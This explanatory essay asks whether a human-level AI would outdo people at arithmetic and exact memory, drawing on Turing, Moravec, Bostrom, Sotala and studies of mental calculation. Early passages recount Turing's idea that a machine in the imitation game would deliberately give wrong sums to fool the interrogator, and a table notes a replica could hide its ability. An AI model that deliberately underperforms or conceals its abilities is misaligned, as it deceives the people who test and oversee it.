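# Would a human-level AI be better than people at arithmetic and memory, or only as good?

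## What "human-level" means and why the answer depends on it

Human-level AI usually means a machine that can do the mental work a person can do. The term has no settled definition, and arithmetic and memory show why this is a problem. People calculate slowly, make mistakes and forget most of what they read. An ordinary computer does billions of sums a second and can store a library of text without error. A machine that matched people in general ability might also have the computer's strengths, or it might share human weaknesses because it had to do what a brain does with about the same resources.

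Suppose a machine can do the whole of an accountant's job, from reading a client's muddled records to deciding which expenses the tax rules allow and explaining the result over the phone. Someone asks it to multiply 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687 without using a calculator or any other separate program. A human accountant would want pencil and paper, would work through about a hundred single-digit products to reach 25,055,043,414,292,555,715, and would quite likely make a mistake. A cheap laptop can compute the answer in under a millionth of a second. Whether the machine would perform like the accountant or the laptop depends partly on how it is engineered and partly on what "human-level" means.

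The two numbers come from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which uses their multiplication as an example of a single operation in a digital computer. The same paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could simply set some arithmetic problems, and the machine would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

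Turing also considered the reverse game, in which a man pretends to be a machine. The man would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. This raises the objection, which Turing called very strong, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought the objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. But the difference matters a good deal to the accountant. A machine can imitate human arithmetic without having human limits, so its success in the game does not show how well it can multiply.

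### At least as good, competitive, or a replica

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for the forecasting project AI Impacts, sorted out the main meanings of "human-level" in notes for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group*). In the meaning she treated as standard, a human-level machine is at least as good as a person at each mental skill and may be better at any of them. Grace expected that in practice it would be much better at many, so that people meeting it would be inclined to call it "very super-human". She reasoned that skills improve at different speeds, so by the time the last one reaches human level, others are far past it.

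She also described a looser meaning, in which the machine is competitive with a person: it has some superhuman talents, lacks some human skills, and is about as useful overall. Grace thought people seldom used the term this way because usefulness is a poor guide to mental ability. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but nobody concludes that the microscope has a superhuman mind. The at-least reading also leaves open which skills count and which people set the standard. The choice of people hardly matters for ten-digit multiplication, but it might for keeping a client's history in mind over several years.

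AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines human-level AI as AI that can "reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". This can be read loosely as the at-least reading again, and AI Impacts adds that people usually do not require the machine to be indistinguishable from a human. A stricter reading of "reproduce" would require a replica, with a human's pauses and wrong digits as well as good judgement. Turing's game requires the machine to replicate only outward behaviour. A brain emulation also replicates internal workings, since it is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. If the owner cannot multiply ten-digit numbers mentally, neither can the emulation until somebody alters it or gives it a calculator.

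Researchers who have tried more recently to measure progress have had to choose between these meanings, and their choice shows in how they add up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the near-synonym artificial general intelligence for an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total. Arithmetic falls under mathematics, quick calculation under speed, and word-for-word recall under long-term memory storage. No area can earn more than 10 per cent, so a machine gets no extra credit for multiplying a billion times faster than a person. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model whose scores are now out of date, got 57 per cent overall, with the full 10 for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

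At a score of 100 this scheme amounts to the at-least reading, because every area has to be full. Below 100 it is an average, and strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes issue with exactly that. It replaces the plain average with a family of averages governed by a number *p*. In the standard formula for such a family, a system with scores x₁ to xₙ gets

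((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and lower values of *p* penalize lopsided systems more. Suppose a machine scores 100 for arithmetic and 20 for learning new facts. Its ordinary mean is 60. At *p* = −1 the result is about 33, and as *p* falls further it approaches 20, the weaker of the two scores. The competitive reading resembles the ordinary mean, and the at-least reading resembles the minimum. People may therefore agree about each of a lopsided machine's skills and still disagree about whether it has "reached human level".

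*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a skill profile instead of a single score. The profile compares a system with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, separately on each of ten faculties, including memory and reasoning. A system could beat the median person on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten, and still be much stronger in some faculties than in others. The paper considers what a system can accomplish, not how it does it, so it rules out the replica reading as a requirement.

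For the accountant, the readings work out as follows.

| Reading of "human-level" | May the machine beat people at ten-digit multiplication? | What remains to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good at every skill | Yes; only falling short would disqualify it | Whether such a machine would in fact be far better at arithmetic and exact recall |
| Competitive overall | Yes, and it may also be worse | Which skills would come out above the human mark and which below |
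| Replica of human behaviour | No, unless it hides the ability | Whether anyone would build one, and whether a replica with a calculator is still a replica |

On the replica reading, a human-level AI is by definition only as good as people at arithmetic and memory, so there is little left to settle with evidence. On the at-least reading, it could be better than people at arithmetic but doesn't have to be.

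### At any cost, or at the cost of a person

"Human-level" is also ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level. Grace's *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) distinguishes a machine that does what a human mind does at any price from one that does it at human cost, meaning that it costs no more to run than a person costs to employ. Grace wrote that people often imagine the two arriving together, but that the expensive machine could plausibly come years earlier and would be much less exciting economically.

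Each version suits different questions. AI Impacts considers the any-cost version relevant to how people will react to human-level AI and whether it might acquire resources illicitly. The human-cost version is the relevant one for the labour market and very fast economic growth. The 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI combined a low price with a high standard by asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" presumably means without human help, so a calculator would be allowed.

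Any of these readings of "human-level" can come with or without a limit on what the machine costs. With unlimited money, a designer can add a multiplying circuit and a vast exact memory to almost anything. If the machine may cost no more than a person, the same budget has to cover every component, and there may be no money left for these extras.

### The machine's vocabulary

Most of the evidence about how AI systems calculate and remember comes from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. These models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equated 100,000 tokens with around 75,000 words, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word.

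The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, and its parameters are the numbers in that web that training adjusts. The knowledge the model has before anyone types a question is stored in these parameters. Nobody entered it fact by fact. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text.

The model would instead receive the accountant's client records through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens this window to a "working memory". Psychologists use that phrase for the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once, and the context window is far larger. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2,500 pages at its estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.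 Fitting a page into the window does not guarantee that the model will recall it exactly.

Computing effort is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can. It also warns that the measure is narrow, because computers need other things too, such as memory. A language model performs vast numbers of correct multiplications to produce a single token, but it can still get the accountant's multiplication wrong, because those operations run the network and are not the calculation the accountant asked for.

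Tool access is the ability to call a separate program, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a database, and use its output. Unaided skill is what a person or a model can do without such programs. The line between the two is not firm. A commenter on the forum post *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math* argued that a calculator would for practical purposes be part of the AI that used it. Burnell and colleagues likewise prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate its parts. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. When they compare machines with people, they want both to have the same access to external tools.

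### The two positions

The disagreement took a clear form in November 2011, in the comments under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter writing as faul_sname argued that an AI that used as much computation as a human would almost certainly be much better than people at the things people are very bad at. A person with a pocket calculator already does arithmetic better than a person without one, and a notebook similarly makes up for poor memory. On this view, even a brain emulation could do at least as well as a human using the programming language Python, and it could plausibly have a faster connection to the computer than typing and reading a screen. faul_sname expected such superiority in only a few domains, but thought that being far better at a few minor skills could still change outcomes a great deal.

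Logos01 disagreed, arguing that an AI requiring that much computation is no more likely than a human to be good at arithmetic or memory. The machine would quite likely have to do all the computation that a person does, leaving no computing power for anything extra. Logos01 also saw no guarantee that the machine would have better access to calculators or storage than people have. A mind running on a computer would not automatically have the computer's other abilities, just as a word processor cannot play video games. Early systems might also be slow, since simulated neurons took longer to process each event than real ones.

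The commenters also used different definitions. Logos01 counted brain emulations as a form of AI, while faul_sname regarded them as humans. Logos01 called it nearly tautological that a human-equivalent AI would be no better than a human at any given function. faul_sname replied that this was true only if "human-level" meant roughly equal ability in every domain, a definition that would cover people, perhaps emulations, and almost nothing else.

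## Why people are bad at arithmetic and exact memory despite powerful brains

faul_sname and Logos01 disagreed about machines, but both took it for granted that people are bad at arithmetic and memory. Psychologists have measured how bad, and the mistakes people make give some clues to the cause. Some possible causes would affect any mind that did a brain's work. Others come from the way human brains evolved, and a machine built differently could escape them.

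### Mental arithmetic

Even one-digit sums take people seconds. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, analysed more than 90,000 problems that 513 people, most of them Argentine, solved in a phone game. They fitted straight lines to the error rates and to the response times, which ran from the moment the problem appeared until the player pressed enter. If P is the product of the two digits, the lines for pairs of different digits are:

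| Operation | Time (milliseconds) | Errors (per cent) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2,060 + 23.7 P | 1.6 + 0.071 P | 7 + 8: 3.4 seconds, 5.6 per cent wrong |
| Multiplication | 2,406 + 35.0 P | 1.56 + 0.211 P | 7 × 8: 4.4 seconds, 13.4 per cent wrong |

The times include reading the problem and typing the answer. In *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language*, people only had to judge whether a given product was right, and they averaged 0.93 seconds on small problems and 1.17 seconds on large ones. The straight lines are also approximate, and a logarithmic curve fits the multiplication times better.

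Adults seem to recall most of these answers from memory, though they sometimes use other strategies. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* summarizes the evidence, which comes from comparing adults with children. First graders take about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number in an addition, as they would if they were counting up from the larger one. Adults take only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which is too fast for counting.

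Looking answers up also accounts for many of the errors. In the phone game, 43 per cent of wrong answers to multiplications were correct answers to a neighbouring problem in the times table. Someone who gets 6 × 8 wrong is more likely to answer 42 or 54 than 47 or 49. One explanation, given in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, is that schoolchildren practise larger multiplications less and come to associate each with several answers, so that 8 × 6 brings up 56 as well as 48. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, report that a one-digit multiplication automatically activates all the others that share a digit with it.

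People may store multiplication facts partly as phrases, which they recall imperfectly, rather than computing the answer as a circuit would. Zimmerman and colleagues found that Spanish speakers answered faster when the digits came in the order that makes the multiplication rhyme, as in "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro", though the study could not rule out an effect of the repeated digit itself.

These small errors add up in a longer calculation. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 25 one-digit products, plus additions and carries. If a person gets each product right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 25 right is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, it rises to 78 per cent. The method also produces five rows of up to six digits, but working memory holds only a few unrelated items. Without paper,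 a person has to add each partial result to a running total, and may forget the total while working out the next one.

Practice helps a great deal. Six of the phone players spent many hours a day on the game and after two weeks could square a three-digit number in under a minute. The record for multiplying ten pairs of five-digit numbers is 51.69 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)*. Aaryan Shukla, who set it in December 2024, also multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35 seconds, and told Guinness World Records that he had practiced two to three hours every day. By the schoolbook method, either record would require between four and five one-digit multiplications a second. Even people this skilled make mistakes. World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024) reports that the fastest competitor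 in one event at that mental-calculation contest finished in 115.26 seconds but made an error, so the title went to someone who took 122.36 seconds.

Some experts calculate by moving the beads of an imagined abacus. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review, describes experts who could answer simple non-mathematical questions while adding ten numbers of three to five digits, without slowing down or making more errors. They had great difficulty when the questions were mathematical. Three national champions could repeat back much longer strings of digits than other people, but not longer lists of letters or fruit. The training apparently gave them a way to use visual imagery for digits rather than a larger working memory in general. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018), which tested the method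 in first- and second-grade classrooms, advises caution about adopting it as a short-term measure.

### What people remember

People are about as weak at exact recall of arbitrary symbols as they are at mental arithmetic. In the memory-sport event 5 Minute Binary, contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then write them down. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the record as 1,467 digits. Each digit is one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so the record holder memorized about 5 bits a second. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards took 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. Memory athletes typically do this by imagining a walk along a familiar route and placing the items along it.

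People retain surprisingly little information over a lifetime. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains around a billion bits from experience, or about 125 megabytes. Spread over seventy years, that is less than half a bit a second. Landauer based the estimate on measured rates at which people take in and lose information, and on how much information they need for tasks that rely on memory. As *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains, this avoids guessing how much each connection in the brain can store. The figure doesn't measure what the brain is capable of, as the title of Landauer's 1988 follow-up makes clear: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

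The brain's physical capacity could be much larger. Zheng and Meister estimate that synapses, the connections between neurons, could store at most about 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of connection strengths would produce a working brain. A person who memorized day and night for a hundred years, at the maximum rate they estimate, would still take in less than 4 gigabytes. The 50-terabyte bound is several hundred thousand times Landauer's estimate. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than the facts require.

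People do, however, remember pictures well. Lionel Standing had shown by 1973 that people could recognize thousands of pictures, but many researchers assumed that these memories contained little detail. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) tested this by showing people pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours. Participants then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. *The Psychologist* reports that they were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88 per cent when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state, such as open instead of closed.

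Comparing this with computer storage takes some care. A choice between two pictures can reveal at most one bit, and because guessing alone would give 50 per cent accuracy, a choice made with 87 per cent accuracy reveals about 0.44 bits. The 2,500 answers therefore demonstrate only about 1,100 bits of memory. The participants must have stored much more, since they did not know which detail the test would ask about, and Brady and colleagues present their results as a lower bound. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes later work by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski, who asked whether this capacity was really visual and found that it depended on what the objects meant. Recognizing a picture is also far easier than reproducing it. The accountant may recognize a client's crumpled invoice among hundreds and still be unable to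 recite its reference number.

### How many operations one multiplication takes

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts the brain's computing power at the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, from the number of synapses and how often they fire. Take the middle of that range, 10¹⁵, and suppose that a person needs five minutes to multiply two five-digit numbers. The brain then does

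10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 300 seconds = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

to produce one answer. The schoolbook method needs about fifty simple steps, counting the additions, so each step costs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The record holder's five seconds per product reduce the total to about 5 × 10¹⁵. Years of practice have made the calculation some sixty times cheaper, and it is still about a hundred trillion times more expensive than it needs to be.

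The roboticist Hans Moravec had made much the same comparison in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million computer instructions a second. He put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second.

Most of the brain's work during those five minutes has nothing to do with the multiplication. The person is also seeing the room, sitting upright and breathing, and cannot switch these activities off to free up neurons for arithmetic. The figure therefore shows how little of the brain's computing power a person can direct to a task like this, not the least computing a brain-like system would need to multiply.

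### Noisy neurons

Zheng and Meister doubt the common explanation that neurons are unreliable and the brain must average over large numbers of them to get a dependable signal. A single neuron conveys about 2 bits with each electrical pulse, and a fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. In a monkey's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, one neuron can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole animal can. They also find little evidence that brains keep large sets of duplicate neurons as backups.

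The mistakes in the phone game are also evidence against the noise explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues found that answers from neighbouring entries in the times table were much more common than answers close to the right number, which looks like confusion between stored facts. If people stored 56 as a quantity and noise blurred it, they should often answer 55 or 57. Random noise might still affect which fact people recall, but it cannot explain most of the gap. It also wouldn't make a machine bad at arithmetic unless somebody built the machine from noisy parts and failed to correct the errors.

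### Evolution's priorities

Moravec argued that people are good at what has long mattered for survival and weak elsewhere. He imagined a landscape with "arithmetic" and "rote memorization" in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared rising computer performance to a flood that had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had just reached the foothills. Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, roughly the reverse of what is true for people.

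People use their brains much more efficiently on tasks that can draw on evolved abilities, as a comparison of chess and arithmetic shows. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec inferred that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. By the same measure, human efficiency at arithmetic is about one part in a hundred trillion. A likely reason for the difference is that chess players can use the brain's powerful pattern recognition, which helps very little with carrying digits.

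Erdil thinks Moravec's version of the evolutionary explanation captures something important but is inadequate. Communication is an old skill, yet computers are still much better at it when measured by information exchanged per second. Erdil therefore requires that a skill be old and that improvements in it have brought large gains in survival or reproduction. Arithmetic meets neither condition. Erdil also suggests that a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers is a sign that evolution has not optimized a skill much. The gap between five minutes and five seconds fits only loosely, because the comparison should hold training time fixed and the record holder has practised for hours every day.

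Erdil points out that the human genome is much too small to specify the strength of every synapse, so evolution must have shaped mainly the brain's layout and its methods of learning. A child then has to learn arithmetic with methods that evolved for other purposes. For example, similar things call each other to mind, which helps people recognize a friend with a new haircut but can also lead them to answer 54 instead of 48 for 6 × 8.

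This explanation gives no reason to expect the same weakness in a machine unless the machine copies the brain, as an emulation does, or learns under similar pressures. Moravec called computers universal machines and thought that one powerful enough to think like a human could also be programmed to imitate other computers of its size. But a machine that learned from examples could be bad at arithmetic for a related reason, if its training rewarded other things and it only picked up arithmetic along the way.

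### One thing at a time

Evolution may explain why people have no built-in multiplying circuit, but billions of neurons ought to be able to learn a better substitute than they do. Zheng and Meister's work suggests one reason they don't. They estimate that human behaviour, across tasks as different as typing and playing Tetris, conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. They count only the distinct actions that matter for a task, ignoring variations such as how hard someone strikes a key. An advanced typist types ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Their other estimates run from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells for daytime vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

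The figure of 10 bits a second includes only information that changes the outcome of the task, which *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) calls "task-relevant information". It does not measure how much computing the brain does to produce each action. A ten-digit answer to a multiplication problem contains about 33 bits, so a person who takes five minutes to work it out produces about 0.1 bits a second, roughly a hundredth of the general rate. The record holder produces about 6. The general limit may explain why champions do not get much faster, but it cannot by itself explain why everyone else is so slow.

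The serial nature of thought is more directly relevant. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products, none of which depends on another, so a machine with enough multipliers could do at once what a person does one step at a time. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which people facing two competing tasks had to put off the second, and research showing that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. When each step takes a second or more and a person can forget the running total at any point, it is not surprising that the multiplication takes five minutes.

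Nobody has convincingly explained why the brain has to work this way. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of decision-making that needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has enough neurons for about 5,000 fruit flies. They discuss the idea that early nervous systems steered a single body towards food and away from danger, which required only one decision at a time, and that human thought inherited this design.

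If the bottleneck is an inheritance of this kind, there is no reason to expect machines to share it. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at thousands of bits a second, and note that StarCraft tournament organizers have to limit computer players to human rates of action. Language models already take in text far faster than people. In 2024, Erdil wrote that many models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them reasonably accurately. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is up to 25,000 bits a second.

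Zheng and Meister also offer a more speculative explanation. People switch between thousands of tiny tasks a day, such as checking a mirror while driving, and the brain may need its billions of neurons to route information between them. If general intelligence requires a lot of such routing, a machine might also have to spend much of its computing power on it, as Logos01 supposed. But this wouldn't imply that the machine had to do arithmetic at human speed.

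### Limits of time, computation and communication

People have one lifetime to learn, one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into somebody else's head. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths argues that these limits explain many features of human intelligence, including fast learning from few examples, breaking problems into parts, and building up knowledge over generations. His argument extends *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019), which treats human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources.

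Long multiplication, as taught in school, breaks a problem too big for working memory into parts that fit. Each generation has to teach the method to the next because adults can't copy their skill into a child. A machine, by contrast, can train on more material than a person could read in a lifetime, and Moravec observed in 1998 that one machine's learning can be copied to others, so every customer's copy starts out fully educated.

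Limited computation is the one constraint that a machine might share with people, particularly if it must cost no more to run than a person. But it doesn't explain bad arithmetic well, because a brain that can spend 3 × 10¹⁷ operations on a multiplication has far more than the fifty or so that the multiplication needs. People lack an efficient way to multiply because neither evolution nor schooling builds one into the brain. A designer could add one to a machine at almost no cost.

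Exact memory is a harder case than arithmetic. If Landauer was right that flexible retrieval depends on far more capacity than the facts require, a machine that retrieved facts the same way might need similar extra capacity. It could then have an enormous memory that was already mostly in use, and still remember the gist of an invoice better than the reference number.

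## What a digital mind does and does not inherit from its hardware

Writers on machine intelligence have listed many advantages that a mind running on a computer could have over a biological one. Only some of these involve arithmetic or exact storage, and a designer would have to build in most of those.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

The best-known list of digital minds' advantages is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it in full. Four of its ten items matter here: speed, storage capacity, reliability and purpose-built modules.

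Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor when Bostrom was writing went through about 2 billion steps a second, ten million times as many. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but it can fit only a hundred or so sequential steps into anything it does in under a second. Long multiplication is partly sequential, because each carry depends on the column before it, so faster steps would help a great deal.

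Bostrom notes that people can hold four or five items in working memory and, by Landauer's estimate, store a billion bits over a lifetime. He says computer hardware can hold far more and retrieve it faster. He warns that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading, but he still expects digital minds to have larger working memories, so an AI doing an accountant's work would not need paper.

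Transistors are also more reliable than neurons, and they don't lose performance after a few hours of work or decay after a few decades. Since neural noise explains little of why people are bad at arithmetic, this reliability would probably help mainly with working for long stretches and keeping lasting records.

Bostrom argues that seeing feels effortless, despite taking a massive amount of computation, because people have dedicated machinery for it. A mind with similar machinery for programming or engineering would have a big advantage over people, who have to rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for such things. Arithmetic is not among his examples, but it ought to be the easiest case, because engineers already know how to build circuits for it.

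The other six items have less to do with the question. Faster internal signals and more components would allow a bigger mind, but not necessarily a more accurate one. The ability to make many copies, and the copies' shared goals, affect what a group of machines can do. Digital minds could also share memories by exchanging files, but only if they stored memories in a standard format, which Bostrom thought the first brain emulations would not do. Finally, software is easier to edit than a brain, which doesn't directly improve arithmetic but does let a designer add a module.

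Bostrom describes all these advantages as "open to" digital minds, which is weaker than saying that every digital mind would have them. The more recent *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts a similar condition on the speed advantage. It argues that even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural pulse, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person, but only once people had worked out how to make computers do the right sort of computation.

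### Sotala on modules and handicaps

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had covered much of the same ground two years before Bostrom's book. Sotala is more careful than Bostrom about what extra hardware buys. Computers have gained power largely by doing more things at once, and Amdahl's law limits how much this can speed up a single task. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided among *n* processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

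1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products, which make up about half the steps. If a mind computes all the products at once but has to do the additions one after another, 25 processors make the calculation only 1.9 times as fast. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might instead act like a larger working memory, letting a mind take more things into account at once.

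A mental module, as Sotala describes it, specializes in one kind of information and processes it efficiently by exploiting its regularities. One proposed new module, which Sotala takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" for computer code. People see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, and a mind with this module would similarly perceive two differently written programs as the same when they compute the same thing. With an arithmetic module, a mind might see that 7 × 8 is 56 as directly as people see colours. Sotala thinks that a mind able to design such modules might eventually outperform people in any domain, even without better hardware, and could pass the modules on to other minds.

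The human handicaps on Sotala's list are mostly faults of judgement. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. People also favour beliefs that are socially useful. A newly designed AI might never have these biases, while an emulation would start with all of them. Procrastination, boredom and fatigue, which Sotala treats separately, matter more for arithmetic. The operators of an emulated accountant could save a rested copy and restart from it whenever the running copy began to tire, so that it stayed alert through hundreds of invoices.

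Sotala concludes that nearly all the advantages apart from hardware and copying depend on minds being easy enough to understand and modify. Designers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, but nobody designed the brain for this, so a brain emulation may be much harder to improve.

### The case for a digital mind that is bad at arithmetic

The forum post *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math* argues against the assumption that an AI would have all the skills of the computer it runs on. A hobbyist can build a basic arithmetic circuit in a weekend, yet people spend years learning the same operations. So a very simple operation can still be hard for a mind to learn.

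The post's explanation is that people learn arithmetic using whatever mental abilities they already have. They begin with visual patterns and later store sums in a look-up table in verbal memory, which the author calls "an absolutely bonkers way to implement arithmetic". The author suspects that learning systems generally build new skills on frameworks they developed for other purposes, even when the fit is poor. If so, a machine that learned other things before arithmetic might end up with a method as slow and convoluted as the human one. In the comments, the author adds that human savants seem to calculate by much more efficient methods, which suggests that neurons are not the real obstacle to efficient arithmetic.

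The argument is weak where it moves from people to learning systems in general, because the post offers little evidence for that step. One commenter replied that addition was a bit hard for the neural networks of the time to learn, but that they could end up much better at it than people. Still, the argument shows that running on a computer is not enough to make a mind good at arithmetic.

Another commenter objected that people are excellent at mathematics, because they can instantly work out how to throw a ball through a hoop. Someone replied that this ability doesn't transfer. According to that person, people have trained to add quantities by drawing a line as long as two others combined, but even after a lot of practice they were accurate only to within a few per cent. Memorizing tables is easier and more accurate. The brain may do something equivalent to difficult calculations when it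 guides an arm, but people can't use those calculations to add two numbers from an invoice.

### Operations in the hardware and operations the mind can use

A mind can use an operation if it can choose the inputs, start the operation and do something with the result. Most operations in a computer that runs a mind do not meet this condition. They produce the mind's thoughts, much as the firing of neurons produces a person's.

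A language model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token, because each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. A parameter is active if the model uses it to produce a given token, and some models leave most of their parameters idle at any one time.

The accountant's ten-digit multiplication has a 20-digit answer. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, describe how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, with one token for each group. At that rate the answer takes seven tokens, and writing it costs

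7 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP.

This leaves out the computation needed to read the question and write out any reasoning. An ordinary 64-bit processor can do the same multiplication with one instruction, or two on designs that return the halves of a long product separately.

About 700 billion of the model's operations are multiplications, but none of them multiplies 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687. Their inputs are parameters and intermediate values in the network, and the model cannot substitute the two numbers in the question. The operations would also be too imprecise, because models commonly run on 16-bit numbers, which carry only about three significant decimal digits. This is enough for running a network, where small errors in individual values rarely matter, but not for exact arithmetic.

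A digital mind doesn't inherit its hardware's reliability either. A reliable chip faithfully reproduces whatever the network computes, including its mistakes, and designers often sacrifice precision to save money. Mohsenvand (2026) reports in *Sketchpad* that when a preliminary version of an arithmetic-trained model ran with its numbers reduced to 4 bits, it went from clearly favoring the correct answer to clearly favoring a wrong one on some problems.

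The same distinction applies to memory. A computer can store 100 billion parameters without error, using 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. But this is an exact record of the parameters, not of the documents the model was trained on. The model may have read the accountant's invoice a hundred times in training and still give the wrong reference number.

### Three designs

Any mind that runs as a program gets some advantages automatically. It runs faster on faster hardware, if the program can use that hardware. Its owner can copy it, with everything it has learned, and keep a backup. But how well it does arithmetic and remembers things depends on its design.

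Suppose first that somebody scans the accountant's brain and runs it as an unmodified emulation. The emulation knows the times tables as well as the accountant does and confuses 48 with 54 just as often. If it gets each one-digit product right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all hundred products in the ten-digit problem right about 37 per cent of the time. Running the emulation faster doesn't change that percentage.

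Speed allows more checking. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than the accountant could do a five-minute calculation in 0.03 seconds. Given simulated pencil and paper, it could repeat the ten-digit problem until two answers agreed, which would take five or six attempts on average if wrong answers almost never matched. Repetition wouldn't catch a wrongly memorized product, which would cause the same mistake every time. Such an emulation could outperform people at arithmetic in the same amount of time without being more accurate than the accountant at any single step.

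This would take an enormous amount of hardware. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that running an emulation at the speed of a living brain would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Even at the low end, five minutes of multiplication would use 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousand times the rough figure for the brain. Running the emulation 10,000 times faster would take at least 10²² FLOP/s.

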